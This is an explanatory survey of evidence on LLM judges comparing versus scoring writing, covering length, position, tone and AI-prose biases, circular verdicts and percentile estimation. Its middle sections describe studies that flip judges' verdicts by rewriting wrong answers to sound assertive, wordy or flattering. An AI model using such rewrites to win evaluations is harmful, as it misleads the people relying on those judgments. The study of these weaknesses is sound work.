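The constructed levels also limit what the experiment can show. Claude wrote more when told to be excellent, so the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, and a judge could recover the intended order by counting words. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answers' win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

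If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate without any effect of length is the midpoint, 57.0%. On that assumption, about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. That association need not be bias, since a longer legal answer may cover more of the issues, and the rewriting may have changed more than length. Still, 57.0% is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, which Yang and colleagues did not adjust for length.

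Real drafts also seldom differ as neatly as these answers did. Claude raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a novelist's second draft may have better dialogue and a slower plot. Yang and colleagues then tested answers with some qualities high and others low. GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing than by scoring (58% against 45%), but no lawyers judged these mixed answers.

Evidence from real exams is less favourable to comparison. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal writing, describes a test by Cope and colleagues on 205 student scripts from four American law exams. GPT-5 followed the professor's grades closely when it used the professor's rubric, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric brought no improvement. Nagl also objects that nobody had checked the rubrics used by Yang and colleagues against graded answers. The large gap in their experiment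 may therefore be due as much to those rubrics as to scoring in general.

### Agreement with markers and readers

Tests on human writing are closer to what users show an assistant. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) used essays by school pupils and by non-native speakers taking the TOEFL, an English exam. Five language models either scored the essays directly or compared them in pairs. For the comparisons, a model read each of 5,000 pairs in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. A small neural network then turned the results into scores.

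Agreement with human grades is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors count more than small ones. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.509 with direct scores to 0.653 with pairwise comparisons on the school essays, and from 0.238 to 0.645 on the TOEFL essays. A more careful scoring method, which marks several traits separately and then combines the marks, reached 0.491 and 0.532 respectively.

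The choice of model also mattered less for comparisons than for scores. On the school essays, the five models' agreement with human grades had a standard deviation of 0.021 when they compared essays and 0.122 when they scored them directly. Mistral-7B, the weakest at comparing, was the exception. Reversing the order of the TOEFL essays changed 51.4% of its verdicts, compared with 17.0% of GPT-4o's, and its comparisons of those essays agreed less with human grades than its trait scores did.

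Part of the improvement may come from where the marks fall on the scale rather than from better ordering, because this measure also penalises marks that are too harsh or too bunched. The comparison method avoids bunching by giving the best essay in the batch the top mark and the worst the bottom mark, and spreading the rest between them. This assumes that the batch covers the whole scale, as a large pile of exam essays may. If the novelist used this method on her two drafts, one would get full marks and the other the lowest possible mark.

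*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum, where readers vote for the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs with similar vote counts and made sure the more popular story was also the newer one, so it had not won merely by being online longer. They also balanced the lengths, because readers' favourites had tended to be longer.

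The best general-purpose model that Fein and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the readers' favourite 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small open models scored 56% to 60%, and models the team had trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. These figures are for 2025 models, and current assistants may do better.

Reddit votes also reflect the tastes of particular readers. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. A model that disagrees with Reddit voters about a quiet story may not be wrong about it. Fein and colleagues also didn't ask the general-purpose models to score the stories separately, so the 73% doesn't show whether a model compares stories better than it scores them.

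More recent work on stories has mostly used ratings. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on LLM judges as mixed and dependent on the task and criteria. It cites a 2026 test by Sun and colleagues in which three models showed fair to moderate agreement with people on 200 stories.

### From test sets to a user's own draft

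The strongest results for comparison come from machine-written text. Anand's judges ranked AI systems, and Yang and colleagues' judges read answers by a single model that had been told what quality to aim for. On human writing, comparison did clearly better than scoring in the essay tests but no better on the law exams. A user can reasonably expect a capable assistant to compare two drafts at least as well as it scores them, but not to come close to Anand's 0.986.

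Who wrote the drafts may matter too. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators found stories by people and by language models largely indistinguishable in quality, while an LLM judge scored the machine-written ones much higher, even though it wasn't told which were which. This experiment used scores, but the same preference could affect a comparison. It should favour neither draft if the novelist wrote both herself, but if an assistant polished the second, a verdict that the second is better may partly reflect this preference.

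The stories in LitBench averaged 550 words, and most of the other texts were essays or answers to a single question. Agreement on short stories doesn't establish that a model can compare two versions of a novel, where the benefit of a change to chapter two may not appear until chapter twenty.

Researchers also get much of their stability from repeating comparisons, which a user can partly copy. The novelist could ask which of her drafts is better in a new conversation, then ask again in another with the order reversed. If the two verdicts conflict, she can call it a tie, as Shibata and Miyamura do. If they agree, she could try a different company's model next, because Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed more than judges from the same family. When two assistants prefer the same draft in both orders, random variation and position bias are less likely explanations,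 but both assistants may still prefer it because it is longer.

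## What can mislead a model when it compares two pieces?

An assistant that always prefers the longer draft will give a novelist the same answer however many times she asks and whichever draft she shows it first. Other assistants with the same bias will agree. Comparing two drafts side by side can even strengthen the bias, because any visible difference between them can become a reason to choose one.

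Let q be how good a draft seems to the judge on the qualities that matter, and b whatever its length, tone or layout adds or takes away. The judge prefers draft 1 when

(q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂) > 0

A feature that only one draft has can bias the comparison. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges exam questions with a right answer in one language and a wrong one in another. When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English answer, whether or not it was right. When both drafts share a feature, its effect cancels out. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), the language of a text shifted judges' scores considerably but barely changed how often they picked the better of two texts in the same language.

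The formula also shows why a model is most easily misled when two drafts are close in quality. When q₁ and q₂ are nearly equal, a small irrelevant difference decides the verdict.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

The same arithmetic applies when a judge scores each draft separately, so it doesn't by itself make scoring safer. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scoring is safer in practice. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. For example, one chatbot had wrongly answered that 15 people boarded a bus, when the right answer was 38. The assertive version read, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

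A preference counted as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Each kind of rewrite flipped about 35% of pairwise judgments, but only 9% to 10% of the preferences implied by scoring each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

In a second experiment, the judges had to decide which of two answers better followed a set of formatting rules, such as including certain keywords. A program had confirmed that both answers followed every rule, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges usually gave the two answers equal scores, but almost never declared a tie when comparing them.

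| Judge | Comparisons flipped by a rewrite | Score preferences flipped | Ties when comparing equal answers | Equal scores for equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The 35% figure may overstate the effect of tone. Many of the original answers came from weak early chatbots, and a much stronger model rewrote them, so the new versions may simply have read better. A neutral rewording would have shown how many preferences flip after any rewrite, but the experiment didn't include one.

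The formatting task allowed a stricter test because the researchers could make one answer clearly worse by having it break one, two or three rules. When the tone was unchanged, both comparisons and scores usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two rules, but scores were hardly affected.

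### Do scores resist distraction or just miss it?

Scores may flip less often than comparisons partly because they are too coarse to show small differences. Suppose a judge would rate the novelist's two drafts 6.1 and 6.2, and a more confident opening adds 0.2 to the weaker one. A judge comparing the drafts would now prefer the weaker one. A judge giving whole-number scores would give both a 6 with or without the new opening, so the scores would seem unaffected by the confident tone, but they would also hide the original difference between the drafts.

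In Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the answers directly, it judged only 3.9% of pairs to be ties. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference ratings favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked the favoured answer in 78.5% of these pairs, so many of the ties had hidden real differences. But direct comparison did worse than scoring when the task was to choose the best of four answers and both methods had the same computing budget.

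Scores can hide irrelevant preferences in the same way. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues played speech recordings to AI judges and changed only the volume. One judge gave the normal and louder clips identical scores but preferred the louder clips in a direct comparison. Human listeners also preferred the louder clips, so sharing a preference with people doesn't always justify it. When the judges explained their choices, they rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict. If text judges behave similarly, the novelist can't rule out a length preference by reading an assistant's reasons, which might mention only pace and voice.

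The coarseness of scores can't explain everything. In the formatting test, the scores were fine enough to reflect a single broken rule, and the better answer still scored higher when the worse one sounded assertive. The novelist would do better to have each draft checked separately for any requirement she can state, such as keeping to one point of view. Comparison is more useful for differences that no rule captures, but an irrelevant difference can also mislead the model more in those cases.

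Tripathi and colleagues used downloadable, open-weight models from 2024, and newer judges have different weaknesses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the models strongly favoured the formatted version, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The models differed more when one answer was a padded version of the other, so the novelist can't assume that every assistant rewards length. Two Gemini models and a Llama model tended to prefer the padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer.

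*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared language models from 2024 and 2026 with "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased than the decision models, but the same prompts tended to mislead both. No one appears to have repeated Tripathi and colleagues' comparison of the two methods on current assistants, so the gap between 35% and 9% may no longer hold.

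### The order of the drafts

Position bias works like a bonus for whichever draft comes first, or for whichever comes second. Suppose the judge finds the novelist's second draft 0.2 points better but adds 0.5 points to the draft it sees first. Draft 1 then wins by 0.3 when it comes first, and draft 2 wins by 0.7 when the novelist swaps the order. If draft 2 were 0.8 points better, it would win in both orders. A reversal therefore suggests that the difference the judge sees between the drafts is smaller than its position bonus.

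Random variation can cause reversals too, but only up to a point. If a judge has no position bias and picks the better draft with probability c each time, its verdicts on the two orders conflict with probability 2c(1 − c), which never exceeds 50%. If it ignores the drafts and picks the first one shown with probability p, the conflict rate is

p² + (1 − p)²

The share of verdicts a model reverses when the two pieces swap places can approach 100%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma model reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. Random variation alone can't explain that rate, but a judge that picked the first option 88% of the time regardless of content would produce it.

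Anand's judges gave the first answer an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, but the effect varies greatly between models. Lukassen and colleagues found that their 2026 language models hardly ever changed a verdict when the answers were swapped. Soumik also found almost no position bias, but used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie; drafts that differ slightly are a harder test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs of news summaries, and on 794 of these it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on only 142 pairs.

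*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports the usual remedy of asking in both orders and treating conflicting verdicts as a tie. On pairs where the verdict depended on the order, the four judges' first answers matched the reference only 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so treating those pairs as ties discards little useful information. On the other pairs they matched it 60% to 69% of the time, so even consistent verdicts were wrong about a third of the time.

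Judging each pair in both orders can leave many pairs undecided. When a Qwen 3.5 model compared edited images in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), swapping the order reversed 60.9% of its verdicts, while repeating the comparison in the same order reversed only 10.5%.

Position bias also affects scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) listed the descriptions of scores from 1 to 5 in different orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would choose the score in each place 20% of the time. On stories written by people, one Gemma model chose the score listed last 29.3% of the time, and a small OpenAI model chose the score listed first 26.4% of the time. Averaging over three to five random orders gave most of the available improvement. A novelist who gives an assistant a scoring guide could try listing the grades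 from best to worst and then from worst to best.

### When verdicts run in a circle

An assistant comparing a novelist's three drafts two at a time might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves the novelist without a best draft. Researchers call such verdicts intransitive.

Position bias can cause this. If the novelist shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, a judge that always picks the first draft will complete the circle. But a circle can also arise from sensible judgments about several qualities. Suppose the drafts rank like this:

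- Dialogue: A, then B, then C
- Pace: B, then C, then A
- Voice: C, then A, then B

Suppose that, of a novelist's three drafts, A beats B on dialogue and voice, B beats C on dialogue and pace, and C beats A on pace and voice. A model that prefers the draft with more advantages will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if it judges each quality correctly. To get a consistent ranking, the novelist has to decide which quality matters most to her.

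Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use an old formula to count circles from the number of wins alone. If a judge compares every pair of n pieces and piece i wins sᵢ times, then

circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all possible groups of three. The second term counts the groups without a circle, which are those where one piece beats the other two. If five chapters win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons, there are 10 groups, 8 of them without a circle, so 2 are circular. Five chapters can produce at most 5 circular groups. Dividing 2 by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a consistency of 0.6, where 1 means no circles.

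A judge that chose at random would give circular verdicts on a quarter of all groups of three. Language models usually do better. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rate for long answers to questions was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A low average can hide high rates for particular texts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compared eight summaries of each article. Depending on the judge, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups were circular, but a third to a half of the articles had at least one circular group. For one article, a judge's verdicts were circular in 30.4% of groups.

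*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that circles become more common in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments as the pieces get closer in quality, so they are likely to occur with three drafts of one chapter. Showing all three drafts at once would force the assistant to give a single ranking, but the third draft can affect how it ranks the other two. When Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one answer, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

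A judge can avoid circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and still be inaccurate. Scoring each piece separately can't produce a circle, because numbers always have an order, and neither can always preferring the longer draft. A judge can also avoid circles within each run but change its ranking between runs, so Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking for both problems. When they had three models rank homeless households and emergency patients by need, Llama produced the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. Removing circles may not improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that judges that reasoned step by step before comparing were more accurate but formed more circles.

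### Human drafts against AI prose

For a writer, a model's most serious irrelevant preference may be for machine-written prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people rated AI and human stories about the same, but an LLM judge strongly favoured the AI stories. It gave all 100 of the AI stories full marks for fluency, creativity, originality and three other qualities, while the 100 human stories averaged 4.43 out of 5 for fluency. The study used a single open-weight judge that gave scores, but other judges have shown the same preference on other kinds of writing.

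Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had a language model write 100 research papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The AI papers reported predicted results, because the model hadn't run the experiments. LLM reviewers still scored the AI paper higher in 66% of the matched pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. When people judged the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI paper, they chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but judging by the LLM reviewers' scores, the AI papers should have won these pairs most easily.

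In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but an LLM judge rated them far below drafts by GPT-5.2, at 310 against 2,490 on a scale like the one used for chess players. With a gap that wide, the judge would be expected to choose the GPT-5.2 draft over the human one in almost every comparison.

Some readers also prefer AI prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human excerpts to prose by prompted AI models. The study's 516 college-educated general readers more often judged the AI prose better written, but they barely agreed with one another. An assistant that favours AI prose may therefore be a poor guide to a literary editor's taste and a somewhat better guide to the general public's.

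Familiarity may partly explain why a model prefers AI prose, since text by similar models tends to be more predictable to it. Zhou and colleagues found that judges slightly preferred predictable answers, but this didn't fully explain their preference for English. It may not fully explain the preference for AI prose either.

Polishing alone can raise a score. When Li and colleagues had a language model reword 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. If the novelist writes a new ending and also has an assistant polish the whole draft, she can't tell which change led to a favourable verdict. She could compare the two endings before any polishing, or have the same assistant polish both so that most of any preference for polished prose cancels out. Some AI revisions do improve a text,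 so she shouldn't reject the polished version just because an assistant likes it, and human readers could tell her whether it is better.

### Famous names and remembered books

When the novelist compares her chapter with a reference piece, the assistant may know that piece far better than it can know hers. The author who calibrated ChatGPT with *The Fault in Our Stars* chose a bestseller widely praised on web pages of the kind language models learn from. A favourable verdict on the book might therefore reflect its reputation rather than the quality of its first page.

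A famous novelist's name on a reference piece could plausibly change an LLM judge's verdict, as other labels have, but there seems to be no direct test of this, and the size of any effect is unknown. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that labelling literary passages as human or AI work shifted AI judges' preferences by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that labels changed the scores of identical texts. Several of the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested favoured an answer labelled as the work of a famous AI model, despite instructions to ignore names.

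Removing the author's name may not be enough, because a model can recognise a well-known passage from its words. If a passage appeared many times in the model's training data, it will be highly predictable to the model, and a judge that favours predictable text might prefer it. An experiment could separate the two effects by taking a famous passage and an obscure one that readers rate equally, and showing them to the model with the true names, with no names and with the names swapped. If the model's judgment changed when the names were swapped, that would show the effect of the name. If it preferred the famous passage when no names were shown, that would suggest it was relying on memory.

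The novelist can do part of this herself by giving an assistant the reference chapter without its title or author, then asking again in a new conversation with both included. If the verdict changes every time she adds them and stays the same otherwise, they are probably affecting it. A good published chapter that few people have written about would be a safer reference than a famous one.

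## How do comparisons become a percentile?

A novelist learns little about where her chapter ranks from hearing that a judge prefers it to one published chapter, unless she knows where the published chapter ranks. If readers place that chapter at the 60th percentile of first novels, the judge's preference suggests that hers is above the 60th. Comparing hers with chapters at other known percentiles narrows the range.

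No More Marking, which assesses pupils' writing for schools in England and Wales, already builds scales from comparisons. People and language models decide which of two pieces is better, and the organisation combines their decisions into a rank order and scaled scores. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that it first asked language models for marks, which often disagreed with the human consensus. Agreement was much better when it asked for comparisons.

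Placing one new piece in a population takes four steps:

1. Draw pieces at random from the reference population, have readers rank them, and choose reference pieces at evenly spaced percentiles. (Which writers belong in that population is a separate choice.)
2. Have an LLM judge compare the user's piece with each reference piece in both orders, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, worth half a win.
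3. Use the Bradley–Terry model to find the standing that makes these results most likely.
4. Convert that standing, and its margin of error, into percentiles.

### Nine comparisons, step by step

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives every piece a strength, α, and a piece's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(i beats j) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ)

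A piece with strength 3 should beat a piece with strength 1 three times out of four. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses this relationship between strength and win rate to turn comparisons of texts into a scale, such as one for how negative an advertisement is.

To place a user's piece among reference pieces, it is easier to work with the logarithms of the strengths, because the chance of winning then depends on a difference:

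P(user's piece beats reference j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − θⱼ)))

Here θ is the standing of the user's piece, in standard deviations above the population average, and θⱼ is the same measure for reference piece j. The constant e is about 2.718. The log-odds of a win are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and they rise by k for each standard deviation of quality. If k is 2, the judge picks the better piece 88% of the time when the two are one standard deviation apart, and 73% of the time when they are half a standard deviation apart.

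A Bradley–Terry scale normally has no fixed zero or unit, but the reference pieces supply both. The readers' ranking gives each θⱼ, and the judge's comparisons of the reference pieces with one another give k, so only θ remains unknown.

Suppose nine reference chapters stand at the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of first novels, quality follows a normal curve, and k is 2. The novelist's chapter wins six comparisons, ties one and loses two. The best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of wins equals the actual number, 6.5:

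Σ Pⱼ = 6.5

No formula gives θ directly, so a computer tries values until the two sides match. They match at about 0.70.

| Reference chapter's percentile | Its standing, θⱼ | Result for the user's chapter | Chance of a win if θ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.28 | Win | 98% |
| 20th | −0.84 | Win | 96% |
| 30th | −0.52 | Win | 92% |
| 40th | −0.25 | Win | 87% |
| 50th | 0 | Win | 80% |
| 60th | 0.25 | Win | 71% |
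| 70th | 0.52 | Tie | 59% |
| 80th | 0.84 | Loss | 43% |
| 90th | 1.28 | Loss | 24% |

The chances in the last column add up to 6.5. On a normal curve, 76% of the population lies below 0.70, so the estimate is the 76th percentile.

The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move if the novelist repeated the exercise with different luck:

standard error = 1 / (k · √Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ))

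The sum under the root is about 1.28, so the standard error is about 0.44. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.16 to 1.57, or from about the 43rd to the 94th percentile. Because the range includes percentiles below the 50th, nine comparisons with a fairly sharp judge aren't quite enough to establish that the chapter is stronger than most first novels.

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to place language models among schoolchildren, with test questions in place of the reference pieces. The share of pupils who answered a question correctly determines its difficulty, and a model's right and wrong answers are used to estimate its ability. Comparing that ability with the distribution of the pupils' abilities gives the model's percentile.

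The novelist could skip the model and count her wins. She won 6.5 of 9, or 72%, which is close to 76%. Counting works here because the reference chapters are evenly spaced and every user would face the same nine. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a test in which win counts and Bradley–Terry estimates were almost identical when the judges compared every pair. When they compared only some pairs, the Bradley–Terry model had a small, steady advantage because it gives more credit for beating strong opponents than weak ones.

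### What more comparisons buy

If the novelist had four reference chapters at each level instead of one, and won the same share of comparisons, the standard error would halve to 0.22. The 95% range would shrink to between the 61st and 87th percentiles, which would support "stronger than most". Halving the error always takes four times as many comparisons, so getting within five percentile points either way would take roughly 260 comparisons.

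She can save some of that by choosing opponents well. A comparison is most informative when each side has a 50% chance of winning, because Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) is largest there. In the example, the chapter at the 10th percentile supplies about 1% of the information and the one at the 80th supplies 19%. If the novelist drew her 27 extra chapters from close to the 76th percentile, the range would be the 64th to the 85th. Similarly, when a judge compares many AI systems with a single reference system, a reference that beats nearly all of them can't show which of the systems it beats are better, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) favours a middling one.

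Nine references can't distinguish between chapters at the top of the scale either. If the chapter won all nine comparisons, the model, like Thurstone's formula, would give no finite estimate. But a chapter at the 76th percentile would have about a 2.6% chance of winning all nine, so nine wins are good evidence that the chapter is in the top quarter, though they don't justify "top 1%".

These standard errors also assume that the comparisons are independent. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* notes that the usual way to fit the model makes this assumption. Counting the two orders as separate comparisons would give 18 results and an apparent standard error of 0.31, but a judge that prefers one chapter will often prefer it again after a swap. Repeating the same nine comparisons has the same drawback, because each repeat carries over whatever the judge happens to like or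 dislike about a particular pair. New reference chapters add more information than repeats do.

### Errors that stay however many comparisons she makes

Suppose an AI assistant polished the novelist's chapter, and the judge's preference for polished prose adds 0.5 to her log-odds in every comparison. Dividing 0.5 by k shows that the estimate is 0.25 standard deviations too high. Her chapter is actually at the 67th percentile, and running a thousand comparisons would narrow the range around the estimate without removing this error.

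The percentiles assigned to the reference chapters may also be wrong. If readers rank a random sample of 100 chapters, the one at the sample's 80th percentile could fall anywhere from about the 72nd to the 88th percentile of the whole population, even if the readers rank the sample perfectly. A wrong value of k shifts the result too. If the judge were less sharp than the novelist assumed, with k equal to 1, the same nine results would give an estimate at the 86th percentile instead of the 76th.

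Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, set out to correct such errors. They wanted to place a new AI system in a ranking based on human votes before any person had voted on it. Their model of a judge's log-odds has one term for sensitivity and another for bias:

log-odds of a win = k(θ − θⱼ) + h

The bias h depends on visible features such as length and formatting. Zhou and colleagues estimate k and h for each judge from older comparisons that have both human and LLM verdicts, then use these estimates to correct the verdicts on the new system. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, this correction placed systems more accurately than the competing methods.

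They also prove that additional LLM comparisons can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the human scores of the reference systems, so beyond some point only more human judgments help. Their correction misses any preference that the recorded features don't capture. If a judge likes the novelist's voice more than readers do, for reasons unrelated to length or layout, it will place her too high.

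The unit of the scale can change between groups of texts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had language models rank the documents found for each of several hundred search queries. A given gap in Bradley–Terry scores meant much more for some queries than for others, and the factor needed to make the gaps comparable varied about threefold. A value of k taken from comparisons of essays may not hold for short stories.

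Schmidt and colleagues linked the groups with five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a document answers the question directly. The comparisons still decided the order within each group, and the criteria set the group's overall level. Across queries, the correlation between the average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The same idea could help a user who has no reference pieces of known standing, but she would learn which requirements her piece is likely to meet, not what share of writers it beats.

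### A cheaper route through scores

An assistant can also produce a percentile without comparing anything directly. It scores a large set of reference pieces one at a time, scores the user's piece with the same prompt, and reports where the user's score falls among the others. If N is the number of reference pieces, L the number that scored lower and T the number that scored the same, then

percentile = 100 × (L + T/2) / N

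Suppose an assistant scores 100 first chapters and gives 62 a score below 8 out of 10, 24 exactly 8, and 14 a higher score. The novelist's 8 puts her at the 74th percentile. If the assistant became two points harsher with everyone, her score would fall to 6 but her percentile wouldn't change. Scoring the references takes 100 calls to the model, but the assistant can reuse the results, so each later user takes one call. Comparing a chapter with nine references in both orders takes 18 calls every time.

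This percentile is less exact than it looks, because the 24 tied chapters span the 62nd to the 86th percentile and the formula takes the middle. A larger set of references wouldn't narrow this range, because about the same share of them would get an 8. Averaging several scores for each chapter, or weighting every possible score by its probability as Wang and colleagues did, would break many of the ties.

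Educational testers call the full version of this method equipercentile matching. It goes one step further and finds the human mark that has the same percentile as the AI score:

matched mark = F_H⁻¹(F_J(s))

F_J(s) is the share of reference pieces that the judge scores at s or below, and F_H⁻¹ converts that share to the human mark at the same percentile. If the assistant's 8 is at the 74th percentile of its scores, it becomes the mark at the 74th percentile of human marks.

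Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested this and other corrections on 62,621 LLM scores of AI-written answers and summaries. Matching reduced the typical error by 31%, but across all the corrections they tried, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. With 200 human-rated examples, the error was typically within 5% or 6% of the lowest it would reach. No method worked well on a set of tasks in which each item had its own scoring guide. The novelist's references should therefore be first chapters judged by the same standard as hers, not a mix of chapters, poems and essays.

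For essays, Sunkavalli suggests that 30 to 100 human-marked examples are enough to achieve most of the error reduction possible through calibration. But the references go out of date when the model changes. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of five version changes. After detecting a change, the user would have to rescore the whole set.

Everyone has to be scored the same way. *S-DAT* (2025), an automated test that measures creativity by how far apart a person's words are in meaning, reports percentiles based on earlier test-takers' scores. One program the researchers tried for measuring those distances inflated them for languages such as Spanish and German, so a Spanish speaker compared against English norms would look more creative than she was.

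One set of references may not suit every kind of work. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 7,083 research papers. When the researchers gave one model guidance written for senior reviewers, the gap between its average score and the human average fell from 1.460 points to 0.199, but the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.377 to 0.387. Differences between research fields remained after they applied a single correction to all papers. If the same holds for fiction, an 8 could correspond to different percentiles for crime novels and fantasy novels.

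### Two studies of conference papers

Conference papers are a good test of the two routes because thousands of them have human scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. They first took 232 papers from 2025, chosen to cover the whole range of reviewers' scores, and then all 11,513 papers with scores. In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini read only the title and abstract, then either scored each paper from 1 to 10 or decided which of two papers was better.

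Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. Elo uses the same kind of win probability as the Bradley–Terry model, but it updates after each result, so the order of the comparisons affects the ratings. Huang and Zhou then rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or more as an acceptance. Kappa, in the table below, measures agreement with the reviewers on which papers reach that threshold, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

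| | Direct scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers, 232 papers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Below-line papers that the method rejected, 232 papers | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Kappa at the fixed line, full set | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Kappa after moving the line, full set | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Model calls per paper, full set | 3 | 12.5 |

Comparison and direct scoring ordered the 232 papers about equally well, but 97% of the direct scores were between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed. GPT-4o-mini gave a 7 to one paper that all three reviewers had given 1 out of 10. Comparison seemed far better at rejecting weak papers, partly because stretching the ratings forced some papers to the bottom of the scale.

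To remove this advantage, Huang and Zhou moved each method's line until it rejected 59.5% of the papers, the same share that fell below the line on the reviewers' scores. This is equipercentile matching at a single point. Direct scores then agreed with the reviewers better than comparisons did, at about a quarter of the cost. Direct scoring also did better when both methods used the same number of calls. On the 232 papers, averaging five direct scores raised their correlation to 0.482, while comparisons reached 0.410.

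Raising the average number of comparisons per paper from 15 to 25 in the full set increased the correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 1,000 papers, also found diminishing returns from extra rounds of comparisons.

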